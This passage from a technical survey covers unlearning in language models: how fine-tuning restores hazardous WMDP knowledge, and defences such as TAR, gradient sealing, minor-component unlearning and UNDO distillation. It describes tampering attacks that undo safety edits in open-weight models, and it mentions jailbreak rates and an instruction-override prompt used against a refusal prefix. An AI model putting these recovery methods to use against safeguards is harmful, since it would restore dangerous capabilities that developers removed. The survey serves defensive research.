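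Fine-tuning undid the edits within 16 gradient steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, which trains against simulated relearning, largely resisted fine-tuning, but the resulting model had difficulty producing fluent text.

Some of the gain could be new learning, because the fine-tuning text included biology papers and Che and colleagues didn't give the same training to a model that had never learned biology. But 16 steps are far too few to teach a model most of what it once knew about a field. Newer methods have slowed this recovery without stopping it. Das and Roy retrained models that had all started from about 40% on WMDP, and those treated with LOCUS, their localised method, regained accuracy more slowly than those treated with the worst of the other methods.

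### Comparison with a model that never learned

Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten material is easiest when a researcher can retrain the model without that material. *UnAct* (2026), which presents an unlearning method for image classifiers, reports that after five steps of relearning, accuracy on a forgotten class of images was 87.3% for its own method, 33.6% for an older one and 0.0% for the retrained model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Both the unlearned and the retrained model receive an update that contains none of the forgotten facts, and only the unlearned model's recovery beyond that of the retrained model counts as a leak.

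Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, come closest to repeating Deeb and Roger's test on a large scale for language models. They started with 398 published models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. To find out whether a model's activations could predict its recovery, they retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of those authors. Their measure counts how often a forgotten name can be read out of the middle and later layers when the model doesn't produce it. In 85% of the 398 models, this happened more often than in the model that had never seen the authors.

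Models with more of this hidden access recovered faster and further, although the measure couldn't predict which facts would return. When Song and colleagues trained a model to lower the measure, it fell, but more knowledge came back after retraining. The training had taught the model to store knowledge where the measure didn't detect it, so developers who train against an internal score still need the relearning test.

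In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure recovery by the amount of training data it takes. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text from which they had filtered most medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to it raised that to only 0.15 million. Regular steps of gradient ascent on medical documents throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

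These counts are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining, and some of these tokens probably helped the models adjust to PubMed's style rather than learn medicine. The model trained with gradient ascent continued to do worse on medical questions than the filtered model throughout a much longer round of fine-tuning, but by the end it did no worse than a model trained with only the medical words masked out.

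Poor recovery can also mean that the edit broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 points after retraining because they stayed broken. Retraining partly repaired another damaged model, whose score rose without any sign that the targeted knowledge had returned. Reports of relearning results therefore need to include the model's general scores before and after retraining.

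### The retain loss doesn't detect hidden knowledge

One reason for these failures is that a model with the knowledge and a model without it can have the same loss on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies this in models with enough weights to fit their training data exactly. In such models, many sets of weights reach the lowest possible retain loss, including the original weights.

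The problem appears even in a model with two weights, which predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The retain set has one example, the input $(1, 0)$ with the target 2, and the forget set has the input $(1, 1)$ with the target 5. Training on both gives the weights $(2, 3)$. But the retain loss is zero whenever $\theta_1 = 2$, so it is the same for these weights as for $(2, 0)$, the smallest weights that fit the retain example. Everything the model learned from the forget example is in $\theta_2$, which doesn't affect the retain loss.

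With squared error, the gradient on the forget example is also zero at $(2, 3)$ because the model fits that example perfectly, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. Block and colleagues prove more generally that if a model fits all its data exactly, a step that combines the gradients of the two losses changes nothing, apart from any random noise the method adds.

They propose finding the simplest model that fits the retain data. Their method allows only changes that preserve predictions on the retain set to first order, and among those it favours small weights. In the example, only $\theta_2$ may change, and making it as small as possible gives $(2, 0)$. The method finds the exact solution for linear models and has weaker guarantees for simple neural networks. The experiments covered poisoned data and image tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language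 model.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because they don't fit their pretraining text exactly, and gradient ascent does change them. But the original model has a KL retain loss of exactly zero and already has low cross-entropy on general text, so only the forget loss pushes training away from the original weights. Training will probably reach nearby weights that block access to the knowledge before it reaches distant weights that lack it.

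After unlearning, a model can look like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, until someone trains it further. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) tested eight methods on image classifiers. Some methods did well immediately after unlearning but produced models that relied on different features from a retrained model. Models with a larger mismatch tended to diverge further from the retrained model after partial relearning.

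### Changes that retraining easily reverses

The direction of an edit also affects how long it lasts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed Llama-3.1-8B's activations on texts the model was meant to forget, using principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The first few components accounted for most of the variation, and gradient ascent and other unlearning losses mainly changed the activations along these directions.

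For each direction $v_k$, they then measured how much of the change retraining reversed:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some direction and retraining brings it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or about 88%. Recovery was often above 90% along the dominant directions and much lower along the minor ones.

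Their explanation is that many texts share the dominant directions, so training on any similar text pushes the activations back along them. Minor directions carry details of individual texts, and the pushes from different texts tend to cancel out. In a simplified linear model of training, recovery after $T_r$ steps is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

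Minor component unlearning, or MCU, therefore removes the average activation and the top few components before computing the forget loss. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of certain blocks to be at right angles to their original outputs. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient itself. Each cell in the table below gives WMDP accuracy before and after retraining on independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

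| Method | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cyber and 64.0% on biology. In the last row, biology accuracy stays close to chance after retraining, and MMLU falls by less than 1 point. This is far better than any result Deeb and Roger found for facts from pretraining. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU does little without it. On cyber, adding MCU to CIR cuts the rise in accuracy from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining. The choice of directions seems to matter. Removing the dominant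 directions left cyber accuracy at 31.6% after retraining, compared with 37.6% for the same number of random directions.

The low scores show that this form of retraining fails to recover the knowledge, but they can't establish that the weights no longer hold it. The relearning test works when uncovering some facts also uncovers the others, and MCU is designed to move the edit into directions specific to individual texts. This may be close to the case that Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss, where each fact is hidden separately.

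### A blocked route to intact knowledge

In Deeb and Roger's experiment with the two halves of the model, the edit blocked the later layers from using information the earlier layers still held. Similar blocking happens in ordinary fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model first learned two separate sets of facts, then trained on new facts that resembled only one of them. Its recall of the other set collapsed and later recovered, although those facts never reappeared in training. According to the paper, fine-tuning had shifted all the old representations together, which hid the facts without erasing them, and the model's internal rescaling undid the shift once it had learned the new facts.

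RMU blocks knowledge in a similar way. The informal note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes it as flooding the activations with "junk".

Knowledge can also disappear for good, but more slowly than behaviour changes. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used artificial grammars with rules at several levels. Fine-tuning on a grammar without some of the rules soon stopped the network from using them. It could then still relearn most of them much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. After much longer fine-tuning, the representations of the rules and most of this advantage were gone. Some rules even took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. If a developer ends unlearning as soon as the test score reaches chance, the knowledge may therefore still be intact. However, longer training can also damage other abilities.

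The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives a more general reason to expect removed capabilities to return. It argues that a capability results from the structure the whole network learned, not from a separate module, so there is no reason to expect removal to take little compute. The post treats any method that leaves this structure in place as suppression rather than removal.

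### Return without any training

A model may still produce a fact that has been completely removed, because it can infer the fact from others it still knows. For example, a model that has forgotten that Anna is Ben's grandmother can work this out if it knows that Anna is Clara's mother and Clara is Ben's mother. Most unlearning methods aim only to keep specific facts or behaviours out of the model's outputs, as *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) notes, so they leave such supporting facts in place.

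*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for chains of supporting facts and scores each chain by the model's confidence in its least certain fact. If a chain has two facts and the model is 90% confident of one and 40% confident of the other, the chain scores 40%. Removing one fact blocks a chain, but several chains may support a target, and each fact the developer removes could be worth keeping. In biology, a missing laboratory step might follow from general principles that every student needs.

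A user can also put the missing material in the prompt. A model that no longer knows a protocol can still read one, explain it and help adapt it, as can a model that never saw such protocols in training. Siddiqui and colleagues see this ability to combine facts and reasoning steps as one reason no one can guarantee that a removed capability won't re-emerge. They recommend safeguards around the model to address this problem. If the weights are public, a user can remove those safeguards, and the main remaining obstacle is finding the material.

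### When a higher cost is enough

Proud and Fram observe that no change to a model's weights can make it impossible to recover a removed capability, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery require substantial resources. Siddiqui and colleagues defend imperfect removal on the same grounds.

Capability removal is a strong defence when users can only prompt the model. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompts raised the biology score after representation rerouting only from 26% to 28%. After ELM, prompts raised the score to 38%, still far below the 71% that tampering achieved. The company that serves the model can also use fine-tuning as a cautious test of the defence. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the capability as the best of Che and colleagues' prompt attacks on 64 of their 65 models, and at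 least as much as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

For public weights, the same defence fails as long as recovery takes only 16 gradient steps, which almost anyone can run. Recovery also has to be done only once, because the first person to restore the capability can publish the restored model. It would therefore have to be hard enough to deter the best-equipped attacker who is willing to share, not just the average one. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold over filtering, to 2.09 million, but that is still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

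## Training against a simulated relearner

A few steps of retraining can undo most unlearning, so a developer can simulate that retraining during unlearning. An inner loop trains a copy of the model to regain the capability, and an outer loop changes the original so that the next copy regains less of it.

Let $a(\theta)$ be the weights an attacker gets by applying a training procedure $a$ to the released weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of procedures the developer considers. The objective is

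$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\;\bigl[-L_F\bigl(a(\theta)\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda L_R(\theta)$$

The attacker picks the training procedure that lowers the forget loss the most, and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss high even after that procedure. The retain term applies to the model before any attack, because ordinary users will run that version. Nobody can search every possible training procedure, so in practice the developer simulates some short fine-tuning runs and averages the results.

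### What the inner loop adds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use a toy network to show that two models can give the same outputs but relearn at very different speeds. A simplified version has two weights, $w$ and $u$, and outputs $w \times u$, where 1 means full capability. Suppose unlearning has set $w$ to 0 and left $u$ at 1. If the developer's loss is half the squared output, its gradient is zero for both weights, so further training doesn't change them. An attacker then trains the output towards 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The output reaches 0.1 after one step and passes 0.5 after six.

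Suppose the developer takes that first attack step on a copy, which then has $w = 0.1$ and $u = 1$. On the copy, the gradient of the developer's loss is 0.1 for $w$ and 0.01 for $u$. Applying this gradient to the original also lowers $u$, which ordinary unlearning had left unchanged. If later outer steps lower $u$ to 0.1 and leave $w$ at 0, one attack step gives an output of only 0.001.

Sondej and colleagues, whose MUDMAN method also trains such a copy, suspect that something similar happens in language models. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning leaves harmful parts of the network dormant, so that gradients don't reveal them, and that training a copy reactivates those parts so unlearning can continue.

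### One outer step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the approach to large language models with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. One outer step works as follows:

1. The developer copies the current model.
2. The copy trains on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might train it. The choice of training text varies between outer steps.
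3. At intervals, for example every fourth step, the developer computes a target loss on a separate batch of hazardous text. This loss is low if the copy still can't predict the text despite its training.
4. The developer averages the gradients of these losses and carries the result back to the original model.
5. On harmless text, the developer computes a retain gradient for the original. The retain loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for changing the model's activations.
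6. The developer adds the two gradients, each with its own weight, takes one step with the original and discards the copy.

Carrying the gradient back is the hard part. After a single attack step of size $\alpha$, the copy's weights are $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_F(\theta)$. If $\ell$ is the target loss, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the original weights as

$$(I - \alpha H)\,\nabla \ell(\theta'),$$

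where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the forget loss. An attack of 64 steps adds 64 such factors. For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Software can multiply by $H$ without writing it out, but it then needs a record of every inner step.

TAR uses a shortcut from meta-learning, which is usually used to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. The shortcut drops $\alpha H$ and treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, so the gradient computed on the copy applies unchanged to the original. In the two-weight example, the exact gradient is 0.091 for $w$ and 0.02 for $u$, while the shortcut gives 0.1 and 0.01. Both signs are right, but the gradient for $u$ is half its exact value.

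Even with the shortcut, the inner loop takes most of the computation. If the developer computes the target loss every fourth step, an outer step takes 64 gradient computations for the attack, 16 for the target loss and one for the retain loss. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps, or 48,000 attack steps, for each hazardous subject, using eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Siddiqui and colleagues say adversarial training requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

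### From self-destructing models to TAR

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, had developed the idea on a much smaller scale. Their goal resembles Google DeepMind's standard for removal. Let $M_n(\theta)$ be the best score on the harmful task that an attacker can reach from weights $\theta$ with $n$ training examples, and let $\theta_r$ be random weights. An ideal self-destructing model satisfies

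$$M_n(\theta) - M_n(\theta_r) \le 0,$$

so it gives the attacker no head start.

The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model was supposed to stay able to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. With an inner loop of 16 steps, the attacker did about as well starting from the protected model as from random weights. An older method that trained against a classifier but didn't simulate fine-tuning had no apparent effect on the attacker's results.

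The experiment also revealed a problem with maximising the forget loss. On a question with two answers, a model can reach a very high loss by always choosing the wrong one, but an attacker can then get the right answers by reversing the model's choices. Henderson and colleagues therefore corrected for reversed answers before computing the loss. Their test covered one harmful task and one useful task, and they trained directly on the useful one, so the results gave little evidence about general ability.

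Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first pushed the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector for each token. For the outer loop, they used a target loss that rewards high entropy in the copy's predictions. When they tried negated cross-entropy instead, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss was low again at later steps. With the entropy target, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

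The table compares TAR with RMU. The last column averages up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Method | MMLU outside the subject | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
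| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cyber | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cyber | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cyber | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

This is a large improvement in resistance, but MMLU scores fall by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Che and colleagues measured a conversation score of 1.2 out of 10 for a TAR model, which suggests that the damage is greater than the MMLU drop indicates. With a quarter of the weight on the target loss, the biology model scored 62.5% on MMLU and 39.9% on WMDP after attack, so the last 4.7 points of resistance accounted for 7.8 points of the MMLU loss.

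The opening stage was essential. Without it, the released model scored 47.3% on WMDP biology before any attack and 35.5% afterwards, so the attackers' training made it worse at the subject. The target loss only measures the copy after training, so a model can satisfy it and still answer hazardous questions before any attack.

Users could still teach TAR models harmless subjects. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its WMDP score by only 2. However, attacks that failed to restore the hazardous knowledge also left the model's general accuracy low. Someone whose training data included some hazardous text could therefore ruin the model by accident.

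TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the conversation score before any attack from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Simulating a small disturbance instead

A cheaper approach replaces the full attack with a small disturbance $\delta$. In their survey of fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general form for such methods. Slightly simplified, it is

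$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \ell(\theta, \delta) + \lambda L_R(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the developer's safety or unlearning loss under the disturbance and $\rho$ limits its size.

In latent adversarial training, the simulated opponent looks for a small change to the model's activations on each example that makes the model give the unwanted answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite that change. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a version aimed at specific harmful behaviours in 2024, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes a model trained this way among the defences it tests. Fine-tuning changes a model's answers by changing its activations, so a model that tolerates disturbed activations may also tolerate some changes to its weights. Simulating this opponent takes much less computation because it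 adjusts only the activations for one example instead of billions of weights.

In sharpness-aware unlearning, the opponent moves the weights by $\rho\, g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss. A small move in this direction undoes the unlearning fastest. The developer then computes a new gradient at the displaced weights and applies it to the original ones. Each update therefore takes two gradients of the unlearning loss, whereas one of TAR's outer steps takes about 80 gradient computations. The aim is to reach a flat region of weights, where small changes in any direction leave the skill suppressed. In the two-weight example, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.1 gives an output of 0.1 when $u$ is 1, but only 0.01 when $u$ is 0.1, so the smaller $u$ puts the model in a flatter region.

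Chongyu Fan and colleagues, who also developed SimNPO, combined this technique with NPO in 2025. The training objective only covers weight changes up to size $\rho$, but an attacker can make much larger ones.

### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues designed gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU) to stop a model from acquiring a capability, even one it never had. GSU targets the gates in the blocks that process each token separately. Each gate computes a number $v$ from the incoming activations and passes it through a function called SiLU, $v/(1+e^{-v})$. The curve is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Its slope is 0.5 at $v = 0$, about −0.05 at −4 and −0.001 at −9. The gradient for the weights that feed a gate is proportional to this slope, so fine-tuning hardly changes those weights if $v$ is negative enough.

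The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy on text about the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise the most. After discarding the copy, the developer trains the original model with an unlearning loss, a retain loss and a seal loss on the selected gates:

$$L_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, v - \tau)^2\bigr]$$

When the threshold $\tau$ is −4, a gate with an input of −1 adds a penalty of 9, and a gate with an input of −5 adds none. GSU runs the simulated relearner only once, to select the gates, so it avoids TAR's repeated inner loops. In the settings used for detailed analysis, GSU sealed 5% of the gates in two to four layers.

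The main tests used models that had not been trained on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers applied a defence to each model, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 200 questions and answers about those 20 authors. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer taken up by the longest ending that the model predicts without error. GSU came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons across six models. On Llama-3.2-1B, the highest extraction strength among attacked models that kept 90% of their general performance was 50% without a defence, 28% with GSU and 31% with the best rival.

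On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the result depended almost entirely on whether the attacker trained on the same questions as the developer. The table gives extraction strength after five passes through the attacker's data.

| Attacker's questions | No defence | NPO | NPO with sharpness-aware training | GSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the developer's | 90.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% | 45.1% |
| Others about the same authors | 90.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

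None of these defences helped when the questions differed. Even with the same questions, the best score among GSU models that kept most of their general performance reached 96% within ten passes. A real attacker probably wouldn't use exactly the developer's examples, so the second row is the more realistic test.

Li, Wang and colleagues also used GSU to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. After 125 attack steps, the model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 34.8% for the RMU model and 65.4% for the undefended model. But attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests raised RMU's average to 64.9%, so the 125-step attack was probably too weak to distinguish a lasting defence from a fragile one.

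Measurements inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model help explain the modest effect. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked all learning through the 10% of channels that seemed most important for learning the facts, but this reduced the attacker's gain by only 24%, so the model evidently had many other ways to learn them. Sealing lowered the average slope of the selected gates by 23% on the attacker's questions, and ten passes of fine-tuning reversed about 70% of that change. These figures come from single training runs.

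### Attacks outside the simulation

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that adversarial training can only be as robust as its inner adversary is strong, and that even small differences in an attacker's settings can defeat it. For example, an early version of TAR had not been trained against simulated attackers who fine-tune on harmless text first and then on biology, and such attacks raised its WMDP biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the inner loop, 500-step versions reached only 29.7%. They could fix this weakness because they had found the attack, but once the weights are public, an attacker can look for one they missed. The final model still had uneven resistance to fine-tuning with small add-on matrices and to some learning rates outside the range used in training.

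Protection extends beyond the length of the simulated attacks. Henderson and colleagues' model, trained with 16 inner steps, held up against attacks of 1,000 steps, and TAR, trained with 64, usually held up against attacks of 500. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried inner loops of 8 to 64 steps, longer loops gave longer protection, so a developer can get more resistance by using more computing. For attacks of between 500 and 1,000 steps, however, the result depended on how the attacker's program shuffled the data.

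The two-weight example suggests why blocking a short attack may only delay a longer one. Lowering $u$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the first attack step 100 times less effective. But each step also makes the next one more effective, and the output passes 0.5 after about 30 steps instead of six. In later independent tests, Zloczower and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that similar defences may slow attackers down but usually fail against longer training or a search over attack settings.

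The developers of these methods don't claim that the protection is permanent. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but that attackers can eventually get around it, and they recommend using it alongside other measures. They assume an attacker who won't spend a significant fraction of the computing used for pretraining. Henderson and colleagues similarly want the harmful use to require so many resources that an attacker would rather start from scratch.

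This is a reasonable aim, but the TAR experiments don't show how much more computing an attacker would need. Their longest reported attacks ran for about 1,000 steps, a tiny fraction of pretraining, and the developer had used 48,000 inner steps to prepare for them. Henderson and colleagues proposed a suitable measure, the computing an attacker saves by starting from the released model instead of random weights, but left measuring it to future work.

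## Distilling an unlearned model into fresh or noised weights

If a released model is no closer to a capability than random weights are, it gives an attacker no head start. A developer could get such a model by training a new one on filtered data, but that requires sorting the whole training corpus first. Distillation avoids the sorting by training the new model on the outputs of a model that has already been through unlearning.

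In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The loss has the same form as the KL retain term, but it compares the student with the unlearned model on all the text, wanted and unwanted. Companies already use distillation to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use distillation to turn suppression of a capability into something closer to removal. Suppose unlearning has made a model's predictions on Korean text useless but left its knowledge of Korean in the weights. A student trained from random weights to match the model's outputs learns only the useless predictions, so it never acquires the knowledge of Korean. The researchers' LessWrong post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, compares the student to an algebra pupil whose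 teacher pretends not to know algebra.

### The starting-weights experiment

The study's first experiment used no unlearning method at all, so a flawed method could not explain the result. The teacher was an ideal model, or oracle, that had never trained on the unwanted material. The researchers set up two versions of the problem:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
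| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Text used for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

In each version, they trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both kinds of material. One started from the weights of a reference model that had both capabilities, and the other from random weights. Both ended with a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero.

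The researchers then trained the two students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that had started from the reference model recovered the capability quickly, while the other relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

The two students would have scored the same on a test of outputs, so even a near-perfect match with an ideal model can't establish removal. This undermines scores such as TOFU's forget quality, which compares an edited model's outputs with those of a retrained one. It also suggests a limit on every loss that acts only on outputs. At best, such a loss makes the model answer like one that never learned the material, and here that was not enough to remove the capability when training began from weights that held it. The match was close but not exact, and the models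 were small, so the experiment doesn't prove that the same gap appears in every model.

Resistance to prompts is even weaker evidence that a capability has been removed. *DUET* (2026) uses a model with a special prompt prefix as the teacher and distils its refusals into the model's parameters. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions largely defeated the prefix but had less effect on the distilled model. This resistance is useful when users can only prompt the model, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to retraining.

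### Distilling from an unlearned teacher

Nobody has an oracle for a real hazardous capability, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers unlearned with MaxEnt, RMU, or gradient ascent plus a retain term. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture, using the original training mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems.

Judged by its outputs, the MaxEnt teacher for language was close to ideal. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, while its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. However, an English loss of 4.94 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.7% for the correct next token, so these models were weak even before the edit.

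In every setting, the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. That teacher had kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on multiplication and division, whereas the MaxEnt teacher scored about 80% and 1.3%. Students copy their teacher's faults, so distillation works less well when the teacher was poorly unlearned.

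The method needs far fewer labels than filtering does. Unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation needs no labels because the teacher's predictions already differ between wanted and unwanted text. But in these experiments, training a student from random weights took about as much compute as training the original model.

### UNDO

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, lowers that cost by keeping part of the trained model:

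1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method. The result serves as the teacher.
2. The developer copies the teacher and damages the copy's weights.
3. The damaged copy learns to match the teacher's outputs until its wanted abilities return.

The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind normally used to start training. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 that meets a random value of 0.03 becomes $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.03$, or about 0.022. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the copy is completely random.

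The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped distillation once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. More noise made the capability harder to relearn but also made the repair take longer. In the language experiment, $\alpha = 0.2$ was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. $\beta$ mattered much less. Adding all the noise at once made distillation faster than adding it in stages.

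To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale between the unlearned teacher and a model trained on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is performance on the unwanted task after the relearning attack. For example, if the unlearned model recovers to 80%, the filtered model reaches 50% and the UNDO model reaches 65%, robustness is 0.5. The 50% figure is realistic, because 500 steps are enough to teach small models a good deal of arithmetic, and the oracle did reach about 50%.

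Lee and colleagues report that, at its strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of filtered retraining with 60–80% of the compute. They measured compute as the number of training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher at each step. Settings that use less compute give much less protection. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute for retraining, and called this "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that no method had offered such a trade-off before, and that better distillation techniques might reduce the compute needed. One of them had expected full distillation to take about a tenth of the compute for pretraining and was surprised that it took about as much as pretraining.

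Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO, at $\alpha = 0.6$, with sharpness-aware training, representation noising, the three basic unlearning methods and UNDIAL, which unlearns by distillation without damaging the weights first. They attacked each model for 40 steps and then for 500. UNDO gave the best combination of retained performance and resistance at both attack lengths, in both language and arithmetic.

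### Results on WMDP

The advantage over other methods disappeared in the WMDP tests, which used a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers made the teachers with MaxEnt or RMU, then distilled them on 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and chat data. Distillation took around seven hours on one GPU.

The researchers attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of retraining, varying the text, its format and the learning rate. Some attacks slightly shrank the weights first, which worked especially well against representation noising. UNDO slowed relearning for both teachers, on biology and cyber questions. But it lowered MMLU scores by a reported 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance.

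The noise level was much lower than in the small experiments, because Gemma couldn't recover from more:

| $\alpha$ (with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked well for language and arithmetic, Gemma performed no better than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation. At that noise level, the language model had needed about 35% of its pretraining corpus to recover, and the arithmetic model about 20%. Gemma's distillation amounted to only 0.015% of its 2-trillion-token corpus. If the language figure carried over, repairing Gemma would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as Lee and colleagues used. A large company could afford that, but it is unknown whether Gemma would then keep both its MMLU score and its resistance.

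The choice of $\beta = 0$ also means that the WMDP experiments added no noise. Multiplying every weight by 0.75 destroys no information, since dividing by 0.75 would restore the original weights. Any lasting removal in those models must have come from the distillation that followed.

### Does lasting removal require damage?

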